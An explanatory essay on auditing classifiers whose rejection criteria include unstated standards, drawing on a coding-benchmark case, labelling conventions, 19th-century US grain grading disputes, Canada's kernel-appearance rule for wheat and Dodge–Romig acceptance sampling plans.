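# Auditing automated classifiers whose rejection criteria encode unstated standards

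## What an unstated standard is and how a classifier acquires one

A classifier is any procedure, human or automated, that sorts items into classes such as accept and reject. Examples include grain inspectors, cameras that grade beef carcasses, programs that score essays, and language models that pass or fail the output of other models. The criteria a classifier applies can differ from the ones its owners wrote down or intended.

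One coding test requires a change to pyreverse, which draws diagrams of Python programs, so that the diagrams show type hints. The automated checks import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix without a function of that name fails. The example comes from OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

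The intended standard is what the organization wants the classifier to reward or reject, in this case code that makes the type hints appear. The stated standard is the part of the intended standard that someone has written down, here the task description. The applied standard is the set of criteria that determine the classifier's decisions, and here it includes a function name. An unstated standard is a criterion in the applied standard that is missing from the stated one.

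Any two of these can differ. In the pyreverse case, the description gives the aim correctly, but the checks depart from it. Written rules can also fail to capture the aim, even when the inspector follows them exactly. The Balanced Scorecard Institute's *Operational Definitions*, a US Navy training module, suggests defining a rust-free surface as one on which a person with 20/20 vision sees no oxidation in good light. An inspector who follows this definition will pass a plate whose rust is too fine to see, though paint may not hold on it. A more experienced inspector who rejects the plate anyway is applying the intended standard rather than the stated one.

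### How unstated criteria get in

Many automated classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and they learn the labellers' habits too. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested a model on tasks from 24 published language-processing papers, giving it each paper's written label definitions but no training on its labels. The model scored below the paper's own method on 34 of 46 test sets. Šuppa and Kopčan judged that the main cause on 18 of those 34 was an annotation convention that the label name leaves out. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. The model applied the label literally and gave it to 85 test posts, while the annotators had given it to 150.

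Deciding why a model fell short is partly guesswork, because a language model drafted the causes and one of the two researchers checked them, with moderate agreement. The researchers got better evidence from a direct test, in which they added 65 sentences spelling out such conventions to the questions the model received. Its score rose by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Fully rewriting the questions raised it by 14.4 points, so the conventions they managed to put into words account for only part of what the model was missing.

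*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) suggests that labellers may develop such conventions by using their own reasoning and procedures where coding guidelines give no specific instruction for a text. When the rules are clear, labellers' errors are mostly random and tend to cancel out over many labels. But a habit that labellers share will skew the labels in the same direction, and a model trained on them will learn it as if it were part of the rule.

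A classifier can also acquire an unstated standard through a proxy, an easily measured feature used in place of the quality that matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested a seemingly harmless one. They wrote four fictional codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments, each forbidding three features. One group of labellers saw only the list of features and marked which were present in each item, and the researchers counted a violation if any of the three was marked. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, with 20 labellers per item in each group.

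Asking about facts produced more violations under all four codes. The share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the school meals, compared with 3.5% of the forum comments. To test whether the first group had lacked context, the researchers told further labellers what setting the features were for, and a significant difference remained. Models trained on the factual labels then found more violations than human judges did. An organization that collected its labels this way would get a stricter filter than people reading the same rule would want, and no one could tell this from the written rule.

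The same experiment shows how a classifier acquires an unstated threshold. Twenty labellers rarely agree completely, so someone has to decide how many votes make a violation. A filter that needs two votes out of 20 will reject many items that a filter needing ten lets through, but the code itself doesn't specify a number. Avedis Donabedian, a scholar of health-care quality whose 1981 definition appears in a National Academies volume, observed that an element used in evaluation often comes with "an explicit or implicit norm". A written standard may therefore name a feature without stating the level at which it counts.

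When no laboratory test can settle a case, an expert panel often supplies the reference judgment, the decision against which an auditor scores the classifier. Beef-grading cameras, for example, are checked against panels of human graders. The auditor then counts the panel's habits as correct. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes experts who tried to mark persuasive sentences in business documents and found that they disagreed about why a sentence persuades, who benefits from the action it describes, and whether a benefit counts if the reader has to infer it. They had to decide whether "return on investment" means only measurable financial return or any gain at all. After rounds of discussion, they settled on nine yes-or-no questions and a rule that only explicitly stated benefits count. If they had voted on the original label instead, those choices would have shaped the data without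 being recorded.

More discussion will not always bring a panel to agreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by ambiguous items, which better guidelines can reduce, from disagreement that reflects different points of view. When panelists disagree because their points of view differ, taking the majority or median builds one side's view into the standard.

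### Criteria that experts never wrote down

Some unstated criteria are desirable, so finding one does not prove that a classifier is faulty. Walter Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939) examines a physics textbook's instructions for measuring the surface tension of a liquid. They call for a "very light" wire frame, a table lowered "carefully" and a reading taken "quickly". A competent experimenter also knows to keep the frame and the vessel free from grease, though some people take "free from grease" to mean clean enough to eat from and some physicists take it to mean baked in a vacuum. Shewhart thought no amount of effort could make such instructions absolutely definite. An experimenter who did only what the text required would get worse measurements.

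In *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1941) gives an example from the US National Bureau of Standards. The bureau could repeat its measurement of a certain electrical resistor to about one part in a million, yet it certified the value only to within 0.005 percent, a margin 50 times as wide. It based the wider margin on years of experience with how similar resistors behave after they go back to their owners. Deming calls this intuition and adds that intuition has to be trained.

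An auditor who finds an unstated criterion therefore still has to ask whether the owner, once shown it, would keep it. The owner of a physics laboratory would keep the rule about grease, but the owner of the coding test probably would not keep the rule about the function name. Methods that recover a standard from labels alone cannot distinguish these cases. In an experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the researchers gave a language model labels that they presented as the work of security analysts, told it that the labels "define the standard a report must meet", and asked it to work out what standard the analysts were applying. A model following instructions like these would include the analysts' bad habits in the new checklist along with their expertise.

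### Two kinds of error

A classifier that accepts or rejects can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| Decision | Item meets the intended standard | Item fails the intended standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| Reject | false rejection | correct rejection |

The false rejection rate is the number of false rejections divided by the number of items that meet the standard. The false acceptance rate is the number of false acceptances divided by the number of items that fail it. Each rate is calculated only from items that meet the standard or only from items that fail it, so the pair is more informative than overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct.

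If 950 of 1,000 items are good, a classifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate. Its false rejection rate is zero, but its false acceptance rate is 100%, and it is useless because the owner would get the same result without it. A classifier that catches 40 of the 50 bad items and wrongly rejects 57 of the good ones makes 933 correct decisions, so its accuracy is lower, at 93.3%. But its false acceptance rate is 20%, its false rejection rate is 6%, and bad items fall from 5% of the supply to about 1.1% of what it accepts.

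That second classifier's reject stream, the set of all items it has rejected, contains 97 items, of which 57 are good. An owner who inspects only accepted items will never see them. Reviewers did examine one reject stream, the 175,010 ballots that Florida rejected in the 2000 presidential election, and O'Reilly's *Operational Definitions* cites their review to show why terms need clear definitions. Whether the 57 matter more than the 40 depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the table doesn't show and the owner has to judge.

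### Agreement and validity

Filling in the table's columns requires knowing which items are good. Usually nobody knows this, so the auditor uses a reference judgment instead. The comparison then measures agreement, which is how often the classifier matches the reference. Agreement is different from validity, which is how well the decisions track the quality or outcome that the standard is meant to protect.

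Suppose a panel judges 1,000 items correctly, except that it habitually rejects 30 good ones for a harmless blemish. A classifier that copies the panel agrees with it on every item and makes the same 30 false rejections. A classifier that ignores the blemish and makes no mistakes agrees with the panel only 97% of the time, so it gets a lower agreement score despite being more accurate.

Deming made the same distinction for physical measurement. Readings that repeat closely under one method show that the method is precise, but they do not reveal any systematic error. Confidence in a true value comes from consistent results across different kinds of experiment, as happened with the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. By that reasoning, a second panel trained in the same school as the first adds little evidence of validity, while a laboratory test or a later outcome adds much more.

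Some statistical work, such as *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026), avoids the problem by defining the true label as whatever label a chosen adjudication protocol, a procedure for settling doubtful cases, would assign. This is sensible for estimation because it gives a fixed reference for measuring error, but it leaves open whether the protocol itself measures the right thing.

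### Standards as tests

Defining a quality by the procedure that measures it is an old idea. The physicist Percy Bridgman put it in extreme form in 1927: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Shewhart applied this idea to industrial contracts. If a specification requires a test method to be accurate to plus or minus 1 percent, buyer and seller can both have evidence on their side, because there are several ways to measure accuracy and repeated measurements differ. Shewhart argued that to make a claim about quality checkable, one must specify the measuring operations, the number of observations, the quantity to compute from them (an average, for example) and the interval within which that quantity must fall.

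Deming, who edited Shewhart's book, illustrated the point with a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". The label doesn't specify whether the blanket is half wool by weight, at what humidity to weigh it, or whether the bottom half could be wool and the top half something else. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, also asks how many pieces a tester should cut from the blanket and how much they may vary. Deming later reduced the requirement to three parts, according to Ministry of Testing's *Operational Definition*, which cites the 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*: a test, a criterion for judging the result, and a yes-or-no decision. Together these make an operational definition, and Deming held that words such as "safe" or "uniform" have "communicable meaning" only once someone has defined them this way.

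The Balanced Scorecard Institute's module uses the blanket as a worked example. The criterion is that the wool is evenly spread and makes up half the blanket's weight. For the test, someone cuts ten two-inch squares from specified places and a technician measures the wool in each. The decision is whether the results meet the criterion. The module doesn't specify how far a square may stray from half before the blanket fails, which is one of the questions Deming asked. Someone in the laboratory will have to choose that threshold, and it will become part of the applied standard without being stated.

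Such gaps seem to be normal in practice. A trainer writing in Quality Magazine has teams define what makes a cracker acceptable, then hand their definition and their box of crackers to another team. In each of hundreds of runs, fewer than 10 percent of teams reached the same count. The figure is the trainer's recollection and the teams were beginners at the task, but crackers are relatively simple to judge.

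This account faces a serious philosophical objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts Donald Gillies's 1972 point that if a measurement method defines a concept completely, the method is automatically valid, and asking whether it measures the right thing makes no sense. In the coding test, "correct" would then mean only "passes these checks", so nobody could call the rejection of a working fix false, and every classifier would have an error rate of zero against its own definition.

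Shewhart and Deming both distinguished a concept from the procedure used to measure it. Shewhart wrote that practical procedures "do not constitute the meaning of the concepts" that inspire them. In *The New Economics*, Deming called an operational definition an agreed procedure for translating a concept into a measurement, and a translation can be poor. Psychologists in the 1950s also recognized that a measure can fail to capture its concept, and they addressed the problem under the name of construct validity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a measure is valid to the extent that it fits with the other things the concept means.

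In practice this calls for a second way to test the same quality. For the pyreverse fix, an auditor can run the repaired tool on a short program that contains a type hint and check whether the type appears in the diagram. That test will also miss things, and Shewhart held that no physical operation ever reaches a true value. But if the fix passes one test and fails the other, the owner can examine that case and decide which test to change.

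## Grain grading disputes from 1856 and the first audits of graders

Before about 1850, wheat buyers in the American Midwest did not use grades. Farmers shipped grain in sacks, the sacks stayed separate until they reached the final customer, and the buyer looked at a sample and made an offer. The historian Cronon points out in *Nature's Metropolis* that the price reflected how plump, clean and pure one family's wheat was.

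Railroads and steam power ended this arrangement. Chicago got its first steam-powered grain elevator in 1848, a tall warehouse in which a belt of buckets lifted loose grain to the top and dropped it into bins. By the late 1850s, moving a bushel from a railroad car to a ship this way cost half a cent, less than a tenth of the cost in St. Louis, where laborers still carried sacks. But a bin partly filled with one farmer's wheat wasted expensive space, so operators wanted to mix grain from many owners. They could do that only if the owners agreed to take back wheat other than their own.

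In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, divided wheat into three categories, white winter, red winter and spring, and set a quality standard for each. A farmer who delivered wheat got a receipt, and anyone holding it could collect the same quantity of the same kind. Once traders trusted the categories, a New York dealer could order thousands of bushels by telegraph without seeing a sample.

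Three categories were too few. Each elevator applied them in its own way, and farmers had been complaining for years that Chicago prices ignored quality. In 1852 a correspondent of the *Prairie Farmer* had described four farmers, each with a different kind of wheat to sell. One brought sprouted wheat, one dirty wheat, one good wheat with dirt and chaff mixed in on purpose, and one clean wheat. All four got between 47 and 50 cents a bushel. When prices collapsed in 1857, many farmers stopped cleaning their wheat properly or added oats and chaff for weight. Chicago wheat sold so badly in the East that merchants passed it off as "Milwaukee Club", the best grade from Wisconsin. One newspaper report suggested that they were selling New York four times as much Milwaukee Club as Wisconsin had grown.

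The Board responded by splitting spring wheat into three grades in 1857. A year later a committee announced that it would be necessary "to reject entirely much of the grain that has heretofore passed as standard", and the Board added a bottom grade called Rejected. Rejected wheat still sold, but at a much lower price. The Board had also appointed an inspector in 1857. It briefly tried working with the elevators' own inspectors, which went badly, and in 1860 it told its chief inspector to hire and train assistants. They examined shipments for a fee and could enter the elevators to check that each bin held the grade its operator claimed.

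### What the written grades left to the inspector

By 1860 the Board had ten grades for wheat alone. No. 1 white winter wheat had to be "plump, well cleaned and free from other grains", while No. 2 was "sound, but not clean enough for No. 1". These definitions don't specify how much chaff makes wheat too dirty for No. 1. In Deming's terms, the grade lacked both a test and a criterion, so the inspector supplied them.

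Spring wheat did have a numerical standard. A bushel of No. 1 weighed more than 59 pounds, a bushel of No. 2 weighed 56 to 59, and anything lighter was Rejected. This narrowed the inspector's discretion but made small differences in weight expensive. Cronon calculates that an ounce on either side of the 56-pound line could change the price by ten cents a bushel, or $50 on a family's crop of 500 bushels. The grade also depended on an accurate scale, and elevators sometimes set their scales to underweigh a shipment and so lower its grade.

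Prices also seem to have affected how strictly inspectors graded. One country dealer observed that inspectors became more particular as the price gap between grades widened. If the dealer was right, the price gap was part of the applied standard, although it was not in the definition of any grade. Prices could also lead traders to seek a lower grade. In June 1868 speculators bought up so much No. 2 spring wheat that it cost more than the better No. 1. Traders who had promised to deliver No. 2 bought No. 1 and had it graded down.

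Farmers said they had sent two carloads of identical wheat to Chicago and had one graded No. 1 and the other Rejected. The Board replied that nobody had shown that its inspectors were dishonest or incapable. In January 1871, it suspended its chief inspector for passing a mixture of No. 3 oats and Rejected barley as No. 2 oats, apparently at the request of one of the Board's own directors. Illinois took over grain inspection that year. By 1874, eastern ports accepted Chicago's grades without dispute.

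Other states and markets wrote their own grades. *The Service of Federal Grain Standards*, published by the U.S. Department of Agriculture in December 1938, describes how far these had diverged before 1916. Some standards required No. 2 corn to be "dry" and others "reasonably dry". One allowed up to 16 percent moisture and another perhaps 15.5. No. 3 oats had more than 30 specifications, with minimum weights from 22 to 29 pounds a bushel.

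Corn with 15.8 percent moisture would pass under the 16 percent limit and fail under the 15.5 percent one, and both inspectors would be following their rules correctly. A trader who knew both limits could plan for this. "Reasonably dry" is worse, because two inspectors in the same market can disagree about the same corn and nobody can show that either is wrong. An inspector can also be strict one month and lenient the next without breaking any rule. The department reported that this happened with wheat from country points, which often got a lower grade in early fall than the same kind of wheat got later, hurting farmers who sold early.

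The department had some reason to exaggerate the disorder it described, because its own service had replaced it. But foreign buyers acted as if they agreed. European trade groups were complaining in large numbers from about 1898, and by 1906 buyers abroad refused to accept any certificates from certain American markets.

### Comparing what came in with what went out

A farmer who suspected an inspector of undergrading could rarely prove it, because the wheat was mixed with other wheat in a common bin. Critics in Wisconsin found a way to look for bias without examining the wheat, and the U.S. Circuit Court for the Western District of Wisconsin heard their evidence in *Globe Elevator Co. v. Andrew* (1906).

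Superior, Wisconsin, lies across the water from Duluth, Minnesota, and grain from the northern plains passed through both ports on its way east. For about ten years, inspectors working under Minnesota's railroad and warehouse commission had graded and weighed the grain that arrived in Superior. They had no legal authority there, were under no official oath, and faced no legal penalty for grading badly. Wisconsin passed a law in 1905 to replace them with its own inspectors, and an elevator company sued to stop it.

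The evidence came from the Minnesota commission's own reports. Someone added up how many bushels of each grade had arrived in the two cities and how many had left. The cities had shipped more high-grade grain than they had received, and less low-grade grain. The newspaper that compared sales of Milwaukee Club with Wisconsin's harvest had reasoned in much the same way.

To illustrate such a comparison with invented numbers, suppose an elevator starts and ends the year empty, and its inspection records show these totals.

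| Grade | Bushels received | Bushels shipped |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 400 | 600 |
| No. 2 | 300 | 300 |
| Rejected | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the three grades sell for $1.00, $0.90 and $0.80, the elevator paid $910 for wheat that it sold for $950. The farmers want to know whether the inspectors cheated them of the $40.

Perhaps 600 of the arriving bushels really were No. 1, and the inspectors marked 200 of them down to No. 2 and 200 bushels of real No. 2 down to Rejected. That would produce exactly this table. The two errors would cancel out in the No. 2 row, so a balanced row doesn't show that the inspectors graded that wheat correctly.

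Honest inspectors could produce the same table. Suppose they grade every arriving lot correctly under Chicago's 1860 weight limits. The elevator mixes its 400 bushels of No. 1, which weigh 61 pounds each, with 200 bushels of No. 2, which weigh 58. The mixture weighs 60 pounds a bushel, which makes it No. 1. The elevator then mixes its other 100 bushels of No. 2 with 200 bushels of Rejected wheat that weigh 55.5 pounds each. This mixture weighs about 56.3 pounds a bushel, just enough for No. 2. That leaves 100 bushels of Rejected. All the wheat is graded correctly both when it arrives and when it leaves, and the elevator still gains $40.

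Cleaning the wheat can have the same effect, because chaff is light and removing it raises the weight of a bushel. Cleaning would normally reduce the total as well, but not if the inspectors had already subtracted the dirt's weight when the wheat arrived.

The comparison can show that the mix of grades changed between arrival and departure, but not why. It also cannot show at which end any misgrading took place, because undergrading on arrival and overgrading on departure produce the same discrepancy. Consistent errors go undetected. If an inspector marked every lot one grade too low on both arrival and departure, the two columns would match.

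Blending was common enough in Chicago to be a political issue in its own right. In Cronon's example, an elevator mixes 1,000 bushels of No. 2 at 59 pounds per bushel with 1,000 bushels of Rejected at 55, producing 2,000 bushels of No. 2 at 57. If the grades differ in price by ten cents a bushel, the elevator earns $100. Farmers felt robbed of this money but found it hard to say how, since every elevator had to mix grain within a grade and any grade covers a range of quality.

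Illinois dealt with this in its 1870 constitution, which forbade Chicago's elevators to mix grades without permission and required them to post weekly notices of how much of each grade they held. Both rules would help anyone comparing flows. The ban rules out mixing as an innocent explanation for a shift in grades, at least where elevators obey it, and the notices provide the opening and closing stocks needed for the calculation. Wisconsin's 1905 law also banned mixing.

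### The missing 26 million bushels

One witness in the Wisconsin case testified that Duluth and Superior had shipped about 26 million more bushels between 1893 and 1902 than they had received, even after subtracting the grain that local mills ground into flour. Blending and cleaning, the innocent explanations for a shift in grades, can't explain the extra bushels, because blending doesn't create wheat and cleaning removes material.

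The court attributed part of the excess to two practices. Inspectors subtracted between half a pound and seven or eight pounds from each arriving bushel for dirt, a deduction the trade calls dockage, but nothing from outgoing grain. Elevators also took half a bushel from every railroad car. The second practice can explain very little of the excess, because taking 2.6 million bushels a year this way would require 5.2 million cars, and the Great Northern, a major carrier of this grain, brought about 500 cars a day to Superior during the season.

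Dockage could explain much more of the excess. The deductions ran from about 1 to 13 percent of a 60-pound bushel. The court put the grain trade on the local railroads at about 40 million bushels a year, so the excess comes to roughly 6.5 percent, within that range. Dockage is fair when the elevator removes as much dirt as inspectors deduct for. The totals don't balance if inspectors deduct more than the dirt weighs, or if the elevator leaves the dirt in and sells it as wheat.

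The figure of 26 million bushels is doubtful. Grain already in store at the start of 1893 would count as shipped but not as received, and the five elevators that the suing company ran in Superior could hold 7.5 million bushels. After deciding the motions, the judge warned in an added memorandum that the figure "may turn out to be an exaggeration, if not a mistake". The Minnesota commission was not a party to the case and had no chance to answer. Nobody had seriously denied the charges in argument, but the judge was ruling on temporary injunctions before any trial, so the opinion doesn't settle the facts.

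The shift in grades is somewhat more reliable than the total. Both came from the Minnesota commission's own reports, but the judge specifically questioned the total in the memorandum. The shift still doesn't prove fraud. To distinguish undergrading from blending, someone would have had to keep a sample of each arriving lot and have a second inspector grade it without knowing the first grade.

The court blocked Wisconsin's law anyway. The judge accepted that a state could punish fraudulent grading and dockage, but held that only Congress could set the standard for grain sold across state lines. He reasoned that traders could hardly buy wheat under one system and sell it under another.

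### Appeals and second looks under the 1916 Act

The Grain Standards Act of August 11, 1916, let the federal government set uniform standards for grain sold or shipped by grade between states or abroad. States, grain exchanges and independent inspectors still did the first inspection, but each inspector now needed a federal license, which the Secretary of Agriculture could revoke. No licensed inspector could be in the grain business or work for a grain merchant or elevator operator.

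Measurement replaced some of the vague words. By 1938 an inspector could read a sample's moisture from an electric meter in less than a minute, so there was less need to argue over "reasonably dry". Inspectors still used their senses to judge other factors, such as whether the grain was musty or sour.

The Act also let anyone with a financial interest in a lot, such as its buyer or seller, appeal its grade to the local federal supervisor. They had to apply within two business days of the inspection, before the grain left the site and while it could still be identified. The supervisor took a fresh sample and regraded the lot, and the new grade replaced the old one. The fresh sample mattered because even a good inspector can assign the wrong grade if the sample is unrepresentative. For a carload of loose grain, samplers had to probe at least five places in the car.

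The U.S. Department of Agriculture counted about 40,000 appeals a year, or about 4 percent of original inspections, which implies roughly a million inspections. The appeal rate doesn't measure the error rate, because some appeals fail and many wrong grades are never appealed. A seller whose wheat gets too high a grade has no reason to complain, and the buyer may be a thousand miles away when the two days allowed for an appeal run out. A small error on a small lot may not be worth appealing.

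Supervisors therefore also checked inspections that nobody had disputed. They reviewed about 200,000 samples a year, roughly one for every five inspections, and around 160,000 of these did not come from appeals. They sampled both grain arriving at a market and grain leaving it, to guard against the pattern that critics had alleged at Superior. For most shipments between markets, they also obtained records of the grades given at the point of origin, so they could compare two inspectors' grades for the same carload, which was impossible with only the totals in the Wisconsin case.

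This was a much stronger audit than a flow comparison, but it had limits. Supervisors gave extra attention to certain classes of grain, so the errors they found would not give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, as a random sample would. They were also checking whether inspectors applied the federal standards as the federal government did, which the previous section calls agreement. If the weight of a bushel were a poor guide to the flour it yields, inspectors and supervisors could agree on every grade and millers could still receive the wrong wheat.

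Some people suspected that Canada's grades had this weakness. Futz's *The relationship between grade and processing quality characteristics* addressed the complaint that the grades of western Canada's main bread wheat gave millers and other users too little information about how the wheat would process. But Canada also relied on a second rule, which tied a kernel's appearance to its quality more closely than any American grade did.

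### Canada's rule about how kernels look

The Canadian Wheat Board and Canadian Grain Commission's *Western Canada's Wheat Quality Control System* (2000) explains Canada's rule, called kernel visual distinguishability. Each of seven classes of western Canadian wheat had its own combination of seed color and kernel shape, distinct enough for an inspector to recognize on sight. A new variety that looked like one of these classes also had to match it in baking quality, disease resistance and field performance. Otherwise, the authorities would not register it, and farmers in western Canada could not grow it for the market.

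Appearance here is a proxy for how the wheat will mill and bake. Most proxies are useful because they happen to correlate with the quality that matters, but the registration system maintained this correlation by keeping out every variety whose appearance would have been misleading. An elevator manager could judge a truckload's class by sight with reasonable confidence, because no registered wheat looked like bread wheat and baked badly. The system also kept quality steady. About 80 percent of the 15 to 20 million tonnes of Canada Western Red Spring, the main bread wheat, that farmers grew each year came from seven varieties.

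The requirement that wheat classes look different could exclude varieties with other strengths. In the 2000 paper, the two bodies gave the hypothetical example of a wheat that resists fusarium, a fungal disease, but looks like a class whose baking quality it lacks. It could not be registered, even though farmers might badly want it. New hard white wheats raised a different problem. They were expected to sell well in some markets, but no distinctive kernel appearance was left for them. The authorities had already registered a few for market testing, although these looked like an existing soft white class.

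Breeders proposed two high-yielding red winter wheats for a class that Canada had just created to supply ethanol plants and livestock feed. The Western Producer's *Winter wheat fate rests with KVD* (2007) reports that in February 2007 a committee of breeders and industry officials rejected them, by 33 votes to 18 and 31 to 22, because their kernels looked like those of Canada Western Red Spring. The same meeting approved a soft white winter wheat for the class, since nobody could mistake its color for red.

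Nobody had misapplied the rule. The two wheats looked like bread wheat, which was enough to refuse them. But an ethanol plant needs starch, whatever the kernel looks like, so for the purpose of the new class these were false rejections. Better training or closer supervision would not have prevented them. When a rule relies on a proxy, people can follow it faithfully and still reject what is wanted, so an audit that checks only whether graders followed the rule will not find these errors.

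Brian Fowler of the University of Saskatchewan, who had bred the two wheats, also questioned whether the proxy worked. Winter wheat breeders said that a red winter kernel's appearance depends mainly on growing conditions and changes from year to year. A variety needed three years of tests, and Fowler said that in five years no red winter line had passed them without trouble over its appearance. He argued that if people can't tell red winter wheat from red spring wheat by eye, the rule protects buyers less than its supporters claim. Fowler had a stake in the outcome, but Rob Graf, a breeder at Agriculture Canada, agreed that the rule had halted winter wheat breeding.

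The rule's defenders worried about what would happen at the elevator without it. Randy Dennis, the chief grain inspector, sympathized with the breeders but said there was no viable alternative yet. The Canadian Wheat Board and Canadian Grain Commission had warned in 2000 that without a quick test, elevators might have to keep deliveries in separate bins for hours or days while a laboratory identified them. If they mixed the wheat instead, some feed wheat would end up in shipments of bread wheat. The rule kept such false acceptances rare at the elevator, where they are hard to detect, by allowing false rejections when a variety came up for registration. Whether that was a good trade depends on the value of the excluded varieties, which is hard to know when farmers can't grow them.

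John Duvenaud, who edited a grain market newsletter, argued in the Manitoba Co-operator's *Killing KVD undermines "branding" of western Canadian wheat* (2009) that the rule also helped the wheat's reputation by letting Canada sell it as a branded product. A buyer could pick up a handful and see that it was Canadian Red Spring. Duvenaud thought it foolish to give that up for ethanol wheat, which would have to compete with Brazilian sugar cane.

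The government dropped the rule for all western Canadian wheat classes on August 1, 2008. According to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2009), the grain industry then set up a voluntary system in which farmers declare what they are delivering. Duvenaud objected that the declarations exposed farmers to unknown legal liability while elevators still had no quick, easy test for identifying a variety. The objection has some force, because a declaration only records who is responsible for a mistake. Without a distinctive kernel to identify the wheat, someone still has to test the grain to find the mistake.

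## Acceptance sampling, from the 1920s: judging a lot from a sample

Testing every item in a shipment costs money, and some tests destroy the item. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. If the military had fired every bullet to test it, none would have been left to ship, but if it had tested none, soldiers might have discovered any faults in battle. The usual answer is to test a sample, as grain inspectors already did when they probed a railroad car in several places. That practice does not establish how large a sample should be or how often it will mislead the buyer.

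In the 1920s, Harold Dodge studied how to judge a lot, meaning a batch of items offered for acceptance together, from a sample. He worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of a company that bought and made telephone parts in huge quantities. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, began with the question "How Much Inspection?" They wanted to protect the buyer from bad lots with as little inspection as possible.

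Dodge and Romig limited the chance that any given bad lot would get past the inspector, whatever the factory did. They made no promise about how many of the delivered lots would be bad, which a buyer would most like to know, because that depends on how often the factory turns out bad lots, and this rate may change.

### How a sampling plan works

Two numbers define the simplest kind of plan. The inspector draws n items at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if there are no more than c. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is the sum of the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c defective items. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the binomial formula for it:

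P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to i = c

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. If a plan has n = 125 and c = 3, and 1% of the items in a lot are defective, the sample has no defective items about 28% of the time, one 36%, two 23% and three 9%. The inspector therefore accepts about 96% of such lots. The same calculation for other lots gives this table.

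| Share of the lot that is defective | Chance that the inspector accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 4% | 26% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 8% | 1% |

A graph of these figures is called the plan's operating characteristic curve. According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, Bell's engineers called it a "probability of acceptance" curve, and the present name came from Colonel H. H. Zornig, who ran an Army ballistics laboratory just before the war.

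The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a lot of a specified good quality. If 1% defective counts as good, this risk is about 4% here. The consumer's risk is the chance that the plan accepts a lot of a specified bad quality, which is about 12% if 5% defective counts as bad. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* puts typical values of each between 1% and 20%. Both risks depend on the quality levels the parties choose. This plan doesn't suit a buyer who can't tolerate lots that are 3% defective, since it accepts such lots about half the time.

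The size of a lot hardly affects the protection that a given sample size provides, unless the sample is a large part of the lot. *Statistical Quality Control* shows that inspecting a fixed percentage of each lot gives uneven protection, though many factories used to do this in the belief that the protection was constant. If 4% of items are defective and the inspector checks a tenth of each lot, allowing no defects, lots of 50 pass 81% of the time and lots of 1,000 pass less than 2% of the time, so a producer benefits from shipping in small lots. With a fixed sample of 20, a lot of 1,000 with 5% defects passes 35.5% of the time, and an infinitely large one 35.8%. An auditor therefore needs a sample of about the same size for ten thousand of a classifier's decisions as for ten million.

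### Choosing the cheapest plan

Many combinations of n and c give the buyer the same protection. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compared several such plans for lots of 1,000 parts from a factory that normally produces 0.45% defects. Under each plan, a lot with 3% defects has at most a 10% chance of being accepted. If a lot fails, inspectors check all the remaining parts and replace the defective ones.

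| Defects allowed (c) | Sample size (n) | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average parts inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 1 | 125 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 2 | 170 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 3 | 210 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.6% | 255 |

Allowing no defects gives the smallest sample but the most total inspection, because more than a quarter of normal lots fail and need full inspection. Allowing two defects gives the least total inspection. If the factory's quality slips, more lots fail and total inspection rises, which gives the producer a reason to fix the cause.

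Inspectors can often save more work by sampling in two stages. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for lots of 1,000 items. If an inspector checks a single sample of 134 and accepts the lot when at most three are defective, a lot with 5% defects passes about 8% of the time. The inspector can get almost the same protection by starting with 88 items, accepting the lot if at most one is defective and rejecting it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector draws 88 more and accepts the lot if the two samples contain at most four defective items in total. For lots with 1% defects, this takes about 106 items on average instead of 134.

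### From telephone parts to ISO 2859

Few companies outside Bell used these methods at first. *Introduction Historical Background*, from the same textbook as *Attribute Sampling Plans*, reports that by 1937 only a dozen or so American mass-production industries had adopted statistical quality control. Its use spread during the Second World War because the armed services bought in vast quantities and could set terms for their suppliers. Dodge and Romig completed sampling tables for Army Ordnance in 1942, and the military trained inspectors and suppliers to use them.

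The Army based its tables on an acceptable quality level, a defect rate the buyer would tolerate, and assumed that a supplier would send one lot after another. A supplier whose quality fell below that level faced stricter inspection and had to take back many rejected lots. Brown and Rutemiller describe the rules in a later military version, MIL-STD-105D. If two of any five consecutive lots fail, the inspector switches to a stricter plan, usually with the same sample size but fewer defects allowed. Five acceptances in a row restore the normal plan. After ten consecutive lots under the stricter plan, sampling has to stop.

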